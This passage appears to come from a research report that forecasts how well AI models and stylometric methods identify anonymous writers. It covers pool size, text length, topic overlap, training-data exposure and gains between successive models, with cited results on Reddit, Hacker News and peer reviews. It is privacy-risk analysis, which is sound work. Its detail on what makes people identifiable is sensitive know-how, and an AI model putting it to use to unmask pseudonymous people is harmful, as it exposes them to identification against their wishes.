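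Both forecasts go far beyond the range in which the researchers had tested the law. The world's population is about 7,500 times larger than the candidate pool in the biggest face test, and a country's 50 million internet users would be a pool 100,000 times larger than the one in the biggest writing test.

Because γ is low for writing, the tail is thin, and κ stays high up to a certain pool size and then collapses. A small increase in entropy can move that collapse to a much larger pool. In the example with equally common descriptions, one more bit doubles the number of descriptions, so the same κ holds in a pool twice as large. Ten more bits would move the collapse to a pool about 1,000 times larger. A forecast for writing style is therefore unusually sensitive to any new method that gets more information out of the same text. Heavy-tailed curves like the one for faces change more gradually.

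### Language models on pools of up to 89,000

The best measurements of how pool size affects language models' accuracy come from Lermen and colleagues, who matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts. They drew smaller pools at random from their 89,000 accounts and measured recall at 90% precision in each, both for embedding search alone and for the full system with reasoning.

| Candidates | Full system | Search alone |
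|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| 100 | 82.0% | 74.0% |
| 1,000 | 68.3% | 47.6% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 40.3% |
| 30,000 | 59.0% | 35.1% |
| 89,000 | 55.2% | 26.6% |

They then fitted a straight line to recall against the logarithm of the pool size. For the full system it is

recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 · log₁₀(N)

so each tenfold increase in the pool costs about nine points. The line gives 45% for 1 million candidates and 27% for 100 million. For search alone the loss is about 14 points per tenfold increase, which leaves 12% at 1 million. That line reaches zero at about 7 million candidates and would give negative recall beyond that, so the researchers report zero. A real search would still find a few people, which is one sign that a straight line can't be right for every pool size.

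The forecast also depends on which pools are included in the fit. All four results for the two smallest pools are whole percentages, which would be unlikely with 987 targets. The researchers probably used far fewer targets there, perhaps ten for the pool of ten. If so, 90% means nine out of ten, and the true rate could be from about 60% to 98%. Refitting the line without these two pools raises the forecast to 49% at 1 million and 35% at 100 million. Leaving out the pool of 1,000 as well reverses most of that increase. A curve that loses a constant fraction of its value with each tenfold increase in pool size, as the scaling law does in large pools, gives the highest forecasts.

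| Curve fitted to the full system's results | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, all six pools (published) | 45% | 36% | 27% |
| Straight line, four pools from 1,000 up | 49% | 42% | 35% |
| Straight line, three pools from 10,000 up | 46% | 38% | 29% |
| Constant-fraction decline, four pools from 1,000 up | 50% | 45% | 40% |

All four curves closely fit the measurements, but they differ by five percentage points at 1 million candidates and by 13 at 100 million. A million is about 11 times the largest pool anyone tested with this system, and 100 million is more than 1,100 times that pool. If errors here resemble those for the machine-learning methods that Rocher and colleagues studied, the forecast for 1 million could easily be off by 10 points and the one for 100 million by more than 20. The forecast for 1 million is still useful, but the one for 100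 million shows little more than that recall would probably be well below 55%.

Lermen and colleagues made a similar extrapolation for Reddit users whose comment histories they had split in two. Recall at 90% precision was 67.3% with 10,000 candidates, and their fitted line gives about 35% with 1 million. They call this a coarse extrapolation with large margins of error. They fitted the line to only three pool sizes (100, 1,000 and 10,000) and left out a pool of ten to avoid overstating success. Recall falls by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in candidates, nearly twice the drop in the Hacker News test, although both systems work in much the same way. If the Reddit trend continued, recall would be only about 3% with 100 million candidates.

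The steeper decline may come from the data. A LinkedIn profile lists employers, schools and job titles, and the Hacker News users had mentioned many of the same things. The two halves of each Reddit history had to be matched through hobbies, opinions and scattered personal details, and were at least a year apart. But the two tests also used different models and different ways of ranking confidence, so it isn't possible to tell how much each factor contributed. A forecaster therefore can't apply one platform's slope to another.

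### Straight lines and the scaling law

The choice of curve can matter a great deal. In Rocher and colleagues' example, κ falls from 0.99 among 100 people to 0.80 among 1,000. For 10,000 people, a straight line loses another 0.19 and gives 0.61, while the scaling law gives 0.21. These figures are close to those for the 2,155 equally common descriptions, and the forecasts differ for the same reason. A κ of 0.61 would require the 10,000 people to form 6,100 distinct groups, but the drop from 0.99 to 0.80 suggests that there are only slightly more than 2,000.

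In that example, the straight line greatly overestimates recall. In the Hacker News data it may underestimate recall, which fell slowly between 1,000 and 89,000 candidates, because a constant-fraction curve ends up above the line. A forecaster therefore can't correct a straight-line forecast by always adjusting it in the same direction. The shape of the measured curve is more useful, since a decline that gets steeper with each tenfold increase in candidates suggests that a collapse may be close, while a steady or slowing decline suggests a heavy tail. A forecaster needs measurements at three or more pool sizes to tell the two apart, and more are better.

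The scaling law is hard to use for forecasts from the Hacker News results because it describes κ, the share of targets the system identifies correctly when it must answer for everyone, while Lermen and colleagues report recall at 90% precision. The two measures agree only when κ is at least 90%. For example, a system that is right about 92% of targets when forced to answer can answer for all of them and still meet the precision requirement, so its recall is also 92%. When κ is below 90%, the system has to abstain on some targets, and it loses correct matches along with wrong ones. How many it loses depends on how well it can tell its good answers from its bad ones, which the law doesn't describe.

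The Reddit experiment shows how large this effect can be. When a model chose the best candidate from each shortlist, recall at 90% precision was 47.8%. Adding the tournament raised recall to 67.3% without changing any proposed match, so κ stayed the same. A larger pool can lower recall even if the true match still comes first, because a stranger who matches almost as well may reduce the system's confidence enough to make it abstain.

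The law also averages over everyone in the pool, but the 987 targets had all once published a link to their LinkedIn profile. It assumes that the target is in the pool, so a forecast for real searches must include the match prior separately. The shortlist stays at 100 candidates as the pool grows, so strangers displace more of the true matches at the search stage.

Researchers could avoid much of this problem by publishing κ for each pool size alongside recall at fixed precision. A forecaster could then use the law for κ and separately estimate what share of the correct answers would meet the confidence requirement. Until then, the straight-line forecasts are best treated as rough estimates for pools up to about ten times the largest one tested.

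### One curve for each technique

One technique's accuracy curve is a poor guide to authorship attribution in general, as results from other techniques show. *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026) gave three open models a text and a list of names, with no writing samples. The best model, Gemma, was right 43.3% of the time with three candidates and 8.0% with 15, while random guessing would be right 33.3% and 6.7% of the time. Gemma was barely better than chance at either size, so the decline mostly reflects the longer list of names and is almost no help in predicting how a method that works would cope with more candidates.

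Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution*, got far better results in much larger pools. (They are not the Zhang and Zhang who tested an agent on news articles.) Their system takes an anonymous peer review and searches all the reviews submitted to a large machine-learning conference in one year (between 27,095 and 75,501) for others by the same reviewer. An embedding search reduces these to 2,000. A language model then compares them in groups of ten, keeps the two in each group most similar to the original review, and repeats this until at most 20 remain.

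Since the reviewers' identities are secret, nine volunteers submitted 25 of their own reviews and reported which of the results they had written. At least one of the top five was theirs in 28% of cases, and at least one of the top 20 in 44%. Random guessing would have achieved 0.03% and 0.13%. The 44% represents 11 of 25 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 27% and 63%. In a pool of posts by 1,500 bloggers, the same system put at least one post by the right author in the top 20 in 94% of cases. The two results can't be used to estimate how accuracy changes with pool size, because the blog pool was smaller but also contained nine other posts by each blogger, while a reviewer may have had only two or three other reviews.

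### The 2025 forecast in light of the 2026 results

By late 2026, the forecast that naming writers among a country's internet users would work "only for a few outliers" looked doubtful. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2 identified from memory who wrote 55% of the conference reviews and 31% of the Reddit comments. It correctly named 26% of the 860 Reddit users at least once. Across the public texts, it reported at least 25% confidence in a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right, so it identified about 22% of the authors at that precision.

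Rocher and colleagues' curve could still be right despite these results. It described one neural network that compared writing samples, and that network might do as badly on millions of people as the law predicts, but nobody has tested it. Fable 5.2 uses a different technique, which draws on subject matter and memory as well as style. In the scaling law's terms, this gives it more bits of information, and for a thin-tailed curve a few more bits can make an enormous difference. Rocher and colleagues had allowed for better techniques with the word "currently", but anyone who took the forecast as a statement about writing in general would have been misled within two years.

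There was already reason for caution when the forecast appeared, because in 2012 Narayanan and colleagues had picked the right blogger out of 100,000 in 20% of cases using style alone. That pool was 200 times larger than the 500 candidates behind the 2025 curve, and 20% is high for evidence that was expected to fade above 1,000 people. The two tests used different texts and amounts of writing, so their results don't directly contradict each other. But a forecaster who had looked at several techniques and given most weight to those tested on the largest pools would have been less confident that writing can't identify people at scale.

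The new results don't refute the forecast for ordinary internet users either. The conference reviewers were researchers, most of whom had published under their own names. On Reddit, Fable 5.2 named the user behind 69% of comments by people with more than 500 posts in the past year. It named the user behind 79% of comments in a C++ programming forum, but only 13% in an anthropology forum. Claude Opus 5.5 named none of the accounts that had no earlier activity in the forum where the comment appeared. Most people write much less in public than these users, so the 2025 forecast may still be right for them. But the exceptions now include a large share of people who write a lot, as well as those with an unusual style or topic. Even 1% of a country's 50 million internet users would be half a million people.

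These results have no known pool size, because a model answering from memory could name anyone covered in its training data, and its developers don't publish how many people that is. A C++ question also narrows the candidates to people who discuss C++, so the effective pool may be a few thousand regular posters. The results therefore can't be placed on any of the curves above, and they don't show how accuracy would change with more candidates.

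The same limit applies to the Hacker News and Reddit lines. Lermen and colleagues measured them with models from late 2025, and a better model could raise the lines, flatten them, or do both. In their data, adding the reasoning stage to search raised recall by 21 points at 1,000 candidates and by 29 points at 89,000. Updating the forecast for a new model doesn't require new data, because the smaller pools are random samples of the largest one. Someone who has the 89,000 accounts can rerun the test with the new model on four or five pool sizes and see whether the slope has changed.

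## Forecasting accuracy as more text and other data become available

A forecast that assumes "more data" about a person has to specify what kind, because four quantities can increase. The first is the length of the target text. The second is the amount of reference text, meaning a candidate's known writing. The third is the overlap between the two, such as mentions of the same films, towns or employers. The fourth is the model's exposure to the person, meaning how much text by or about them is in its training data.

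These quantities often grow separately. Someone who starts a blog under their real name adds reference text immediately, but adds exposure only when a developer trains a new model on the blog. A pseudonymous gardening account can run for years without overlapping with its owner's LinkedIn profile. The three identification methods also rely on different quantities. Pool matching depends on the target text, the reference text and their overlap, while naming from memory depends on the target text and exposure. Agent search can use all four, but only if the agent can find the reference text.

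### Length of the target text

Researchers studied how text length affects attribution long before language models could name authors. In *Does Size Matter?*, Eder (2010) looked for the shortest sample that gives stable results when authors are compared by how often they use common words. He later estimated this at about 5,000 words. A follow-up, *Short Samples in Authorship Attribution*, lowered the estimate to less than 2,000 words, but only for texts with a clear authorial signal. The method never attributed a few of the novels correctly, however long the samples were. Researchers can spot such cases only when they already know the author. An average curve of accuracy against length therefore hides some people whom more text would not help identify.

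Most online posts are much shorter than 2,000 words, although Narayanan and colleagues had some success in 2012 with three blog posts at a time. Language models need even less text. Desai and colleagues tested Claude Fable 5.2 on stories of 181 to 20,947 words. It named the author of 4 of the 29 stories under 500 words (13.8%) and 13 of the 30 stories over 4,000 words (43.3%). With so few stories, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 31% for the short ones and from 27% to 61% for the long ones. The rate for long stories could be higher by as little as 6 percentage points or as much as 49.

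Length may not explain all of that advantage. Computational Stylistics, a website where researchers in the field present their work, warns against comparing naturally long texts with naturally short ones because they tend to belong to different genres. This set has the same problem because it mixed short stories with excerpts from novels. Well-known authors may also have written more of the long pieces. A better test would cut each piece to several lengths and ask the model about each version.

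Accuracy was also higher on longer peer reviews, but length may again not be the only reason. In the set that Desai and colleagues collected from their own team and two students, Fable 5.2 named the writer of 68% of ordinary reviews and 31% of meta-reviews, which are much shorter. A meta-review also summarises other people's opinions, so it probably contains less of its writer's own thinking, and all 132 meta-reviews came from only two people.

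Every comment in the Reddit test had at least 200 words of the user's own text, so the 31% success rate doesn't apply to a typical one-line reply. But someone trying to find the owner of a pseudonymous account can treat its whole comment history as one long text, because the account already links the comments.

### Amount of reference text

Reference text matters because one sample gives an unreliable picture of how someone writes. This effect has been measured with LUAR, an authorship model that Rivera Soto, Miano and colleagues introduced in *Learning Universal Authorship Representations* (2021). LUAR is a neural network that converts writing into embeddings, ideally placing texts by the same author close together. They used Amazon reviews, fan fiction and Reddit comments to test whether what it learned from one kind of writing carried over to others. According to *Grammar as a Behavioral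 Biometric* (2024), one version of LUAR was trained on more than 300 million Reddit comments by a million users who had posted 100 to 1,000 times in a year.

*PersonalBench* (2026) tested LUAR on blogs, a kind of writing it had not trained on, using 2,500 same-author pairs of samples and 2,500 different-author pairs. It reported the result as an AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen same-author pair gets a higher similarity score than a randomly chosen different-author pair. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means the scores separate the two kinds of pair perfectly. LUAR's AUC was 0.76 with single posts and 0.96 when it combined five posts. A simple comparison of the words in single posts had an AUC of 0.54.

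An AUC of 0.96 sounds close to certain identification, but it describes a contest against one stranger at a time. In a large pool, the true author has to beat everyone. The average number of strangers who score higher than the true author is roughly

(1 − AUC) · N

With 10,000 candidates, that is 2,400 strangers for single posts and 400 for five posts. The extra posts make the list of likely candidates six times shorter, which would help a system that passes a shortlist to a language model, but they usually aren't enough to identify the author. Individual authors' ranks also vary widely around the average. An author with a very unusual style may rank first, while another ranks in the thousands.

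The Reddit experiment by Lermen and colleagues, in which a system matched the earlier and later halves of users' histories, used far more text. Each user had to have been active for at least three years and to have at least 100 comments in each half. The 67.3% recall therefore applies to established accounts and can't be used as a forecast for an account with ten comments. A forecaster with such a dataset could measure the effect of the amount of text directly by cutting every history to 10, 30 and 100 comments and running the system again at each length, which would keep the people the same.

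### Overlap between the target and the reference text

More reference text helps mainly when it has something in common with the target. The test in which Lermen and colleagues linked users of different film forums shows how much this matters. A language model turned each set of comments into a list of films with estimated ratings and dates, and recall rose steeply with the number of films that appeared on both lists:

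| Films in common | Users | Recall at 90% precision | 95% range | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% | 2.6–3.6% | 1.2% |
| 2–4 | 3,693 | 8.4% | 7.6–9.4% | 2.5% |
| 5–9 | 1,118 | 23.2% | 20.8–25.7% | 7.1% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% | 41.9–54.4% | 17.0% |

The four rates at 90% precision average 8.5% when weighted by the number of users, which equals the overall recall. This suggests that the researchers set one confidence threshold for everyone. If so, nine in ten answers were right across the whole test, but that share may have been lower for users with one film in common and higher for those with ten.

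A few shared details can greatly reduce the number of candidates. If one candidate in 20 has discussed a certain film, knowing that the target discussed it reduces 9,781 candidates to about 490. A second such film leaves about 24, and a third leaves about one. This assumes that people's choices of film are independent, which they aren't, and that each film is fairly unusual. If one candidate in three has discussed each film, it takes eight or nine films to get down to one person. The measured rates are closer to this second case. Knowing about one film that one candidate in 20 has discussed would more than make up for a tenfold increase in the number of candidates.

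To forecast how overlap will grow, suppose that a person might mention any of T films and picks them at random. If they discuss m films on one account and n on the other, the expected number in common is

m · n / T

If someone could mention 400 films and discusses 20 on each of two accounts, the accounts will have one film in common on average. If both accounts grow to 40 films, the expected overlap is four, and at 80 films it is 16. In the table, these overlaps correspond to recall of about 3%, 8% and 48%. Doubling only one account's list would double the expected overlap, while doubling both quadruples it. People return to their favourite films, which increases the overlap, but their interests also change, which reduces it. The formula is most useful for showing that two active accounts can become much easier to link without either revealing a new kind of information.

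The test excluded anyone with no films in common, so a forecast for randomly chosen pairs of accounts must include them, with recall near zero. Users with more films in common had probably also written more about each film, so the table combines the effect of overlap with some effect of length.

### Exposure in a model's training data

Outsiders can't see how much of a person's writing a leading model has trained on, so researchers use proxies. Desai and colleagues counted the posts and comments each Reddit user had made in the same forum between June 2025 and May 2026. They then asked models to identify who wrote comments dated after 22 September 2026.

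| Posts and comments in the forum that year | Comments tested | Named by Fable 5.2 | Named by Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47 | 2% | 0% |
| 1–50 | 569 | 13% | 7% |
| 51–200 | 254 | 33% | 18% |
| 201–500 | 223 | 54% | 29% |
| Over 500 | 165 | 69% | 36% |

The 2% in the top row is one comment out of 47, so the true rate for people who were inactive in the forum could be as high as 11%. These people may also have been active in other forums, which the count does not include.

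For fiction writers, the substitute was the number of ratings their books had on Goodreads, a book review website. Fable 5.2 named the author of 4% of stories by people with no Goodreads profile, 18% of those by people with fewer than 100 ratings, and 50% of those by people with 1,000 to 10,000. It named the author of each of the 34 stories by the 24 writers with more than 10,000 ratings. Ratings measure an author's readership rather than how much they have written. A popular novelist appears in training data through reviews, interviews and quotations as well as books, so someone can become easier to identify because other people write about them.

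How much an academic has published is a poor guide to how well AI can identify them. Desai and colleagues compared several measures with the share of each reviewer's 2020 machine-learning conference reviews that Fable 5.2 attributed correctly. The rank correlation (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) was 0.13 for the reviewer's number of papers, 0.11 for citations, and 0.31 for how often the reviewer's name appeared near the name of a machine-learning conference in Dolma, an open collection of text for training models. The correlations may be weak partly because most of the reviewers were published researchers, who vary less on these measures than the general population does.

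The model's own familiarity rating, from 0 to 3, was more useful than the past year's activity. The researchers asked for each rating twice and took the average. For Reddit accounts, the ratings by Claude Opus 5.5 separated those it could identify from those it couldn't with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for activity. An AUC of 0.89 means that a randomly chosen identified account has an 89% chance of having a higher rating than a randomly chosen unidentified one. The rating was also informative among accounts with similar activity. Depending on the activity level, Opus 5.5 identified between 17% and 56% of accounts with an average rating of at least 1.5, and at most 14% of the others.

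The rating also indicates how dependable an identification is. When the researchers ran Fable 5.2 five times on each Reddit comment, it was right all five times for 93% of comments by users it had rated 3 and 0.4% of comments by users it had rated 0. One model's ratings also predict, to some extent, whether another model can identify someone. Opus 5.5 named 35% of the public peer reviewers whom Google's Gemini 4 Argon rated at least 1.5, and 4% of the rest.

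However, a model can still identify accounts that it gives a low rating. Of the 126 Reddit comments that Gemini 4 Argon attributed correctly, 70 came from accounts it had rated below 1.5. For Opus 5.5, it was 35 of 208. A forecaster should therefore check how many of a model's correct attributions came from low-rated accounts before using its low ratings to tell people that they are hard to identify.

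### Forecasting one person's risk as an account ages

The activity table can give a rough forecast for one person, such as someone who writes long comments in a single Reddit forum and made 40 posts and comments there last year. If their activity doubles each year, they will make 80 next year, then 160, 320 and 640. The chance that a model of Fable 5.2's ability, trained on the latest year's posts, could name them from one new comment would rise from 13% to 33%, stay there for another year, then rise to 54% and 69%.

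The sudden jump in the second year comes from the width of the bands, and a smooth curve through them would be more realistic. If the comments were independent, sampling error would give a range of 10% to 16% for the 13% figure and about 61% to 76% for the 69% figure. The real ranges are wider because some users contributed several comments.

The forecast then has to account for the date when the model's training data ends. Fable 5.2's training data ends in June 2026, so anything the person posts in autumn 2026 can't help that model identify the person from memory. Those posts can immediately make the person easier to find by pool matching or agent search, which use current data. The risk from memory would increase in steps, as developers release models trained on newer text.

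Steady accounts are harder to place in the table. Someone who makes 40 posts a year for five years has written 200 in total but is still in the lowest active band. A model may have trained on all five years of posts, so this person is probably easier to identify than a newcomer with the same recent activity. The table doesn't show how much easier, so a familiarity rating for the username is especially useful for these accounts.

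The percentages also apply to single comments, not to a person's overall risk. If each comment had an independent 13% chance of giving its author away, ten comments would give a 75% chance of at least one success. But comments by the same person aren't independent, because a model that hasn't learned about the account will usually fail on all of them. If success depended only on the account, the chance would stay at 13% however many comments the searcher tried. The Reddit data suggest that the second case is closer to the truth. Fable 5.2 was right about 24% of a user's comments on average and named 26% of users at least once. However, the test had only 1,244 answered comments from 860 users, so it provides little evidence about what would happen with dozens of comments from each.

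### Why comparing users doesn't prove what more posting would do

Lermen and colleagues conclude that the probability of being linked rises with each piece of information a person posts. That is plausible on average, but comparing different users can't establish it. Reddit users with more than 500 posts a year differ from occasional users in other ways. They may have stronger opinions, narrower specialities or more recognisable habits, and other users may mention them by name. If so, some would be easy to identify even if they posted less, and an ordinary user who started posting more wouldn't reach 69%.

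Accuracy also depends on the forum. Fable 5.2 did far better in the C++ forum than in the anthropology one. Desai and colleagues suggest that AI developers may have included more text from programming forums in training data because it helps models learn to code. If very active users are concentrated in such forums, part of the link between activity and accuracy is due to where they post. A forecaster should therefore compare users within the same forum wherever there are enough of them.

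Guessing could also produce some of the gradient. A model that attributes every comment it can't place to the forum's most prolific member will be right whenever that member wrote the comment and wrong otherwise, without recognising anyone's writing. This can't be the main explanation for Fable 5.2's results, because its more confident answers were usually right, but it may account for some of its less confident successes. If so, posting more would make a person more likely to be named correctly, but also more likely to be blamed for comments they didn't write.

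Experiments that vary the amount of text for the same authors are better evidence of cause and effect. *Short Samples in Authorship Attribution* took samples of different lengths from the same novels, and *PersonalBench* similarly compared one post with five from the same collection of blogs. Both found that more text helps, at least for most authors, which supports a causal effect for target length and reference text. The equivalent experiment for exposure would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with a person's posts and one without. A cheaper alternative would be to follow the same accounts over several model releases and compare users whose activity had increased with similar users whose activity had not.

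### Data that accumulates

People can stop posting, but they can't easily reduce the data that others already hold. Lermen and colleagues built their Reddit histories from comment archives that anyone can download. If a user deletes a comment after someone has archived it, it stays in the archive. Old data releases can also become more revealing as search methods improve. Ko and colleagues tested an AI agent on the search histories that AOL published in 2006, which were still available 20 years later.

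Data breaches are another source of identifying information. If a forum's leaked user records pair pseudonyms with email addresses, a searcher may be able to name people without analysing their writing. The success rates above don't account for leaked records, so they could understate the risk to users of a breached forum.

An anonymous text can therefore become easier to attribute without changing. The conference reviews in Desai and colleagues' largest test date from 2020, when the reviewers had no reason to expect that a general-purpose AI model could recognise them. Six years later, Fable 5.2 named the writers of more than half of the reviews. Someone deciding whether to publish an anonymous text should consider how long identification would be harmful and what reference text they and others will produce in that time.

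Deleting a post may keep it out of the next model's training data but, as Desai and colleagues point out, doesn't remove it from existing models. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, which makes the knowledge in that copy unavailable to the public. But developers can't recall copies of models whose weights anyone can download, such as the three that named people without web search in Wen and Li's tests.

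Storing more data doesn't always make identification more accurate. People change jobs, move house and lose interest in old hobbies, so a ten-year-old profile may have little in common with what someone writes today. Lermen and colleagues could still match most of their Reddit users across a one-year gap, but they tested only that length of gap, so their result doesn't show how quickly old data loses its value. New models might also have access to less text from some forums if those sites restrict access or developers change what they collect. A forecast for the next few years should allow for both problems, with accuracy rising for people who keep posting about the same subjects and rising less, if at all, for those who have stopped posting or changed subjects.

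## Forecasting accuracy as models improve

Claude Opus 5.5 named the user behind 17% of the Reddit comments that Desai and colleagues collected. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released 48 days later, named the user behind 31%. Accuracy can't keep growing by the same factor, since two more such increases would take it past 100%. Forecasting the next model's accuracy requires results from more than two models and some idea of what caused the gain.

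### Measuring successive models

The forecaster should run successive models on the same texts with the same prompt, then convert each success rate p into log-odds:

L = ln(p / (1 − p))

Log-odds are −1 when p is 27%, 0 when it is 50%, 1 when it is 73% and 2 when it is 88%. Equal steps in log-odds change p by less and less as it nears 0% or 100%, so a straight line on this scale can never predict a rate below 0% or above 100%.

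The next step is to plot the log-odds against release date, which shows how quickly accuracy is rising. A second plot, against a general capability index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, shows whether models that are better in general are also better at identifying people. Before making a forecast, the forecaster should fit a line to all the models except the newest and see how well it predicts the newest model's result. The forecast then needs an interval at least as wide as the error in that prediction.

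Small changes in procedure can look like progress. On the ICML reviews, Fable 5.2 scored 50.1% when Desai and colleagues required an exact match with the reviewer's name, and 55.4% when they allowed abbreviated first names and missing middle names. That difference is almost as large as Fable 5.2's lead over Opus 5.5 on the same reviews. Scores also vary when the same test is repeated. Five runs of Fable 5.2 on the Reddit comments gave 29.9% to 31.1%, while three runs of Opus 5.5 on a mixed set of 176 texts gave 21.6% to 25.6%. A gap of four points on a test with fewer than 200 texts may therefore be random variation.

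Tests that use public writing also stop being useful once models have trained on the answers. The Reddit comments from autumn 2026 are online next to their authors' usernames, so future models may train on both. The ICML reviews don't have this problem as long as they stay private, so they are the best test for tracking models over several years.

### Five models on the same reviews

All five models below tried to name the authors of the private ICML 2020 reviews.

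| Model | Released in 2026 | Reviewers named | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 9 November | 55.4% | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 22 September | 48.8% | −0.05 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 13 October | 37.7% | −0.50 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | 29 September | 22.3% | −1.25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (DeepSeek) | 10 September, updated 17 October | 5.4% | −2.86 |

These results are a good ranking of models in late 2026 but a very poor basis for estimating a trend. A line fitted to the release dates and log-odds of Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon slopes slightly downwards and predicts about 26% for Fable 5.2, less than half the true figure. With three models from three companies, a 95% interval around that prediction would cover almost everything from 0% to 100%. The differences between companies are far larger than any change over seven weeks.

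Comparing the two Anthropic models removes the difference between companies, but it doesn't measure progress over time. Anthropic sells Fable and Opus as separate lines, and Fable costs more. In another part of the study, Fable 5.2 cost $195 per 1,000 documents and Opus 5.5 cost $55, partly because Fable 5.2 ran at a higher reasoning setting. Fable 5.2's direct predecessor is Fable 5.1, which came out on 1 September, three weeks before Opus 5.5. Desai and colleagues didn't test Fable 5.1 on naming people. If Fable 5.1 would have scored close to Fable 5.2, most of the apparent progress in those 48 days was made before the period began.

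### How the gain differs between tests

Desai and colleagues ran both Anthropic models on six sets of texts, and two Google models, Gemini 4 Argon and the newer Gemini 4 Carbon, on five of those sets. The gains below are in log-odds.

| Texts | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 | Gain | Argon | Carbon | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 48.8% | 55.4% | 0.26 | 37.7% | – | – |
| Public journal reviews | 15.2% | 21.4% | 0.42 | 16.9% | 18.8% | 0.13 |
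| Research papers | 34.7% | 46.2% | 0.48 | 31.7% | 31.9% | 0.01 |
| Researchers' own private reviews | 41.2% | 56.0% | 0.60 | 40.7% | 40.3% | −0.02 |
| Stories | 19.9% | 32.0% | 0.64 | 18.7% | 19.7% | 0.06 |
| Reddit comments | 16.8% | 31.1% | 0.80 | 10.0% | 12.0% | 0.20 |

The gain on Reddit comments, for example, is ln(0.311/0.689) − ln(0.168/0.832), or −0.80 + 1.60 = 0.80. The same change of model produced a gain of only 0.26 on the ICML reviews. This difference is too large to be explained by sampling error. If every text were independent, the 95% ranges would be about 0.22 to 0.31 for the ICML reviews and 0.61 to 1.00 for Reddit. The true ranges are wider because several texts often share an author, but even ranges twice as wide would not overlap.

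A forecast that uses the gain from the wrong test can therefore be far off. Another step of 0.80 would raise Fable 5.2's Reddit accuracy from 31% to 50%, while a step of 0.26 would raise it only to 37%. On the ICML reviews, the same steps would raise accuracy to 74% and 62%, respectively.

A new release can add little accuracy. Google's Carbon came out four weeks after Argon and cost several times as much per document, yet its accuracy was within one percentage point of Argon's on three of the five sets and two points higher on the others. Models also rank differently on different kinds of text, so no single capability score could predict which model does better on each kind. GPT-6.1 Sol named the writers of 22.8% of the stories, compared with 19.9% for Opus 5.5, but only 9.3% of the researchers' own private reviews, compared with 41.2% for Opus 5.5.

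Models with the same accuracy can also differ in how dangerous they are, because a searcher needs to know which answers to trust. Across the public texts, Opus 5.5 was right 16.9% of the time and Gemini 4 Carbon 16.7%. Among answers given with at least 25% confidence, 76% of Opus 5.5's were right, compared with 53% of Carbon's. Fable 5.2 gave more such answers than Opus 5.5, and 87% of them were right. Carbon named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence in 3.1% of its answers, compared with 0.4% for Opus 5.5. A forecast of recall at fixed precision should therefore track how reliable each model's confidence is as well as its accuracy, since either could improve without the other.

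### What the 0.94 correlation measures

Desai and colleagues report a close relationship between models' general capability and their accuracy on a task other than identifying anonymous people. Models judged whether a person or an AI had written a text and whether its ideas came from a person or an AI. Across 61 models, the correlation between accuracy and the Epoch Capabilities Index was 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. The share of texts for which a model got both judgments right rose from 27% for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to 59% for GPT-5.2 in late 2025 and 91% for Fable 5.2.

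That curve is a poor basis for forecasting how often models will name people. A model can recognise AI writing from habits that appear in millions of texts, but it can name a person only if it has learned about that person. GPT-6.1 Sol was as good as Opus 5.5 at recognising AI prose (93% for both) and slightly better at recognising AI ideas (90% compared with 87%), but it named fewer than half as many ICML reviewers.

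The AI-detection study shows how researchers could get the missing data. It covered 72 models released over more than two years, and the researchers could still run nearly all the older ones in 2026. They tested only six models on naming people, all released between September and November 2026. Their naming experiments cost an estimated $2,700, excluding some additional tests, so money is probably not the main obstacle to testing older models on the same texts.

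### Larger models

The Reddit gain could have come from a larger or better-trained model, from more reasoning about each text, or from training data that contained more about the users. These causes may not continue at the same pace, which matters for forecasting.

The clearest evidence on size comes from small models that anyone can download. Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot Style Transfer LLM Log-Probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification*, tested whether a larger model is better at matching writing styles. First, a language model rewrites the anonymous text in a neutral style. A second model then sees a sample of a candidate's writing next to a neutral version of that sample, followed by the neutral version of the anonymous text. The researchers measure how probable this model finds the original wording:

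score = log P(anonymous text | its neutral version, the candidate's sample, the sample's neutral version)

If the candidate wrote both texts, the sample should make the original wording easier to predict. The system chooses the candidate whose samples give the highest average score.

The researchers tried this with two versions of Meta's Llama, one with 1 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and one with 8 billion.

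| Texts | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction, 2012 test | 44% | 71% | 1.16 |
| Fiction, 2018 test | 52% | 70% | 0.78 |
| Fiction, 2019 test | 72% | 89% | 1.13 |
| Company emails | 23% | 21% | −0.07 |

The larger model was much better on fiction but no better on emails. Google's Gemma models also improved on all three fiction tests between 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, with no change on emails. Miralles-González and colleagues think the emails were too noisy because the set included erroneous messages. If so, poor data can cancel out the benefit of a better model.

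On a related task, deciding whether two texts have the same author, the average F1 score over 11 tests was 0.67 for a model with 1 billion parameters, 0.72 for one with 8 billion and 0.75 for one with 24 billion. The largest model came from a different company, Mistral, so the last increase may be due to its training as well as its size. Miralles-González and colleagues say that researchers need to test larger models to observe scaling laws properly. Results from three sizes of model from two companies aren't enough to predict the accuracy of models that may be hundreds of times larger.

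How the researchers used a model mattered more than its size. When they prompted a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model to compare the texts and output a conclusion, the better of two published prompts had an average F1 of 0.57. The 1-billion-parameter model scored higher when they used its probabilities. Testing a new model with only one prompt may therefore miss much of what it can do, and a better method could make existing models more accurate.

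These experiments always gave the model samples of each candidate's writing. They are useful evidence about matching text to an author in a known pool, but they don't show how quickly models get better at naming people from memory as they get larger.

### More reasoning about each text

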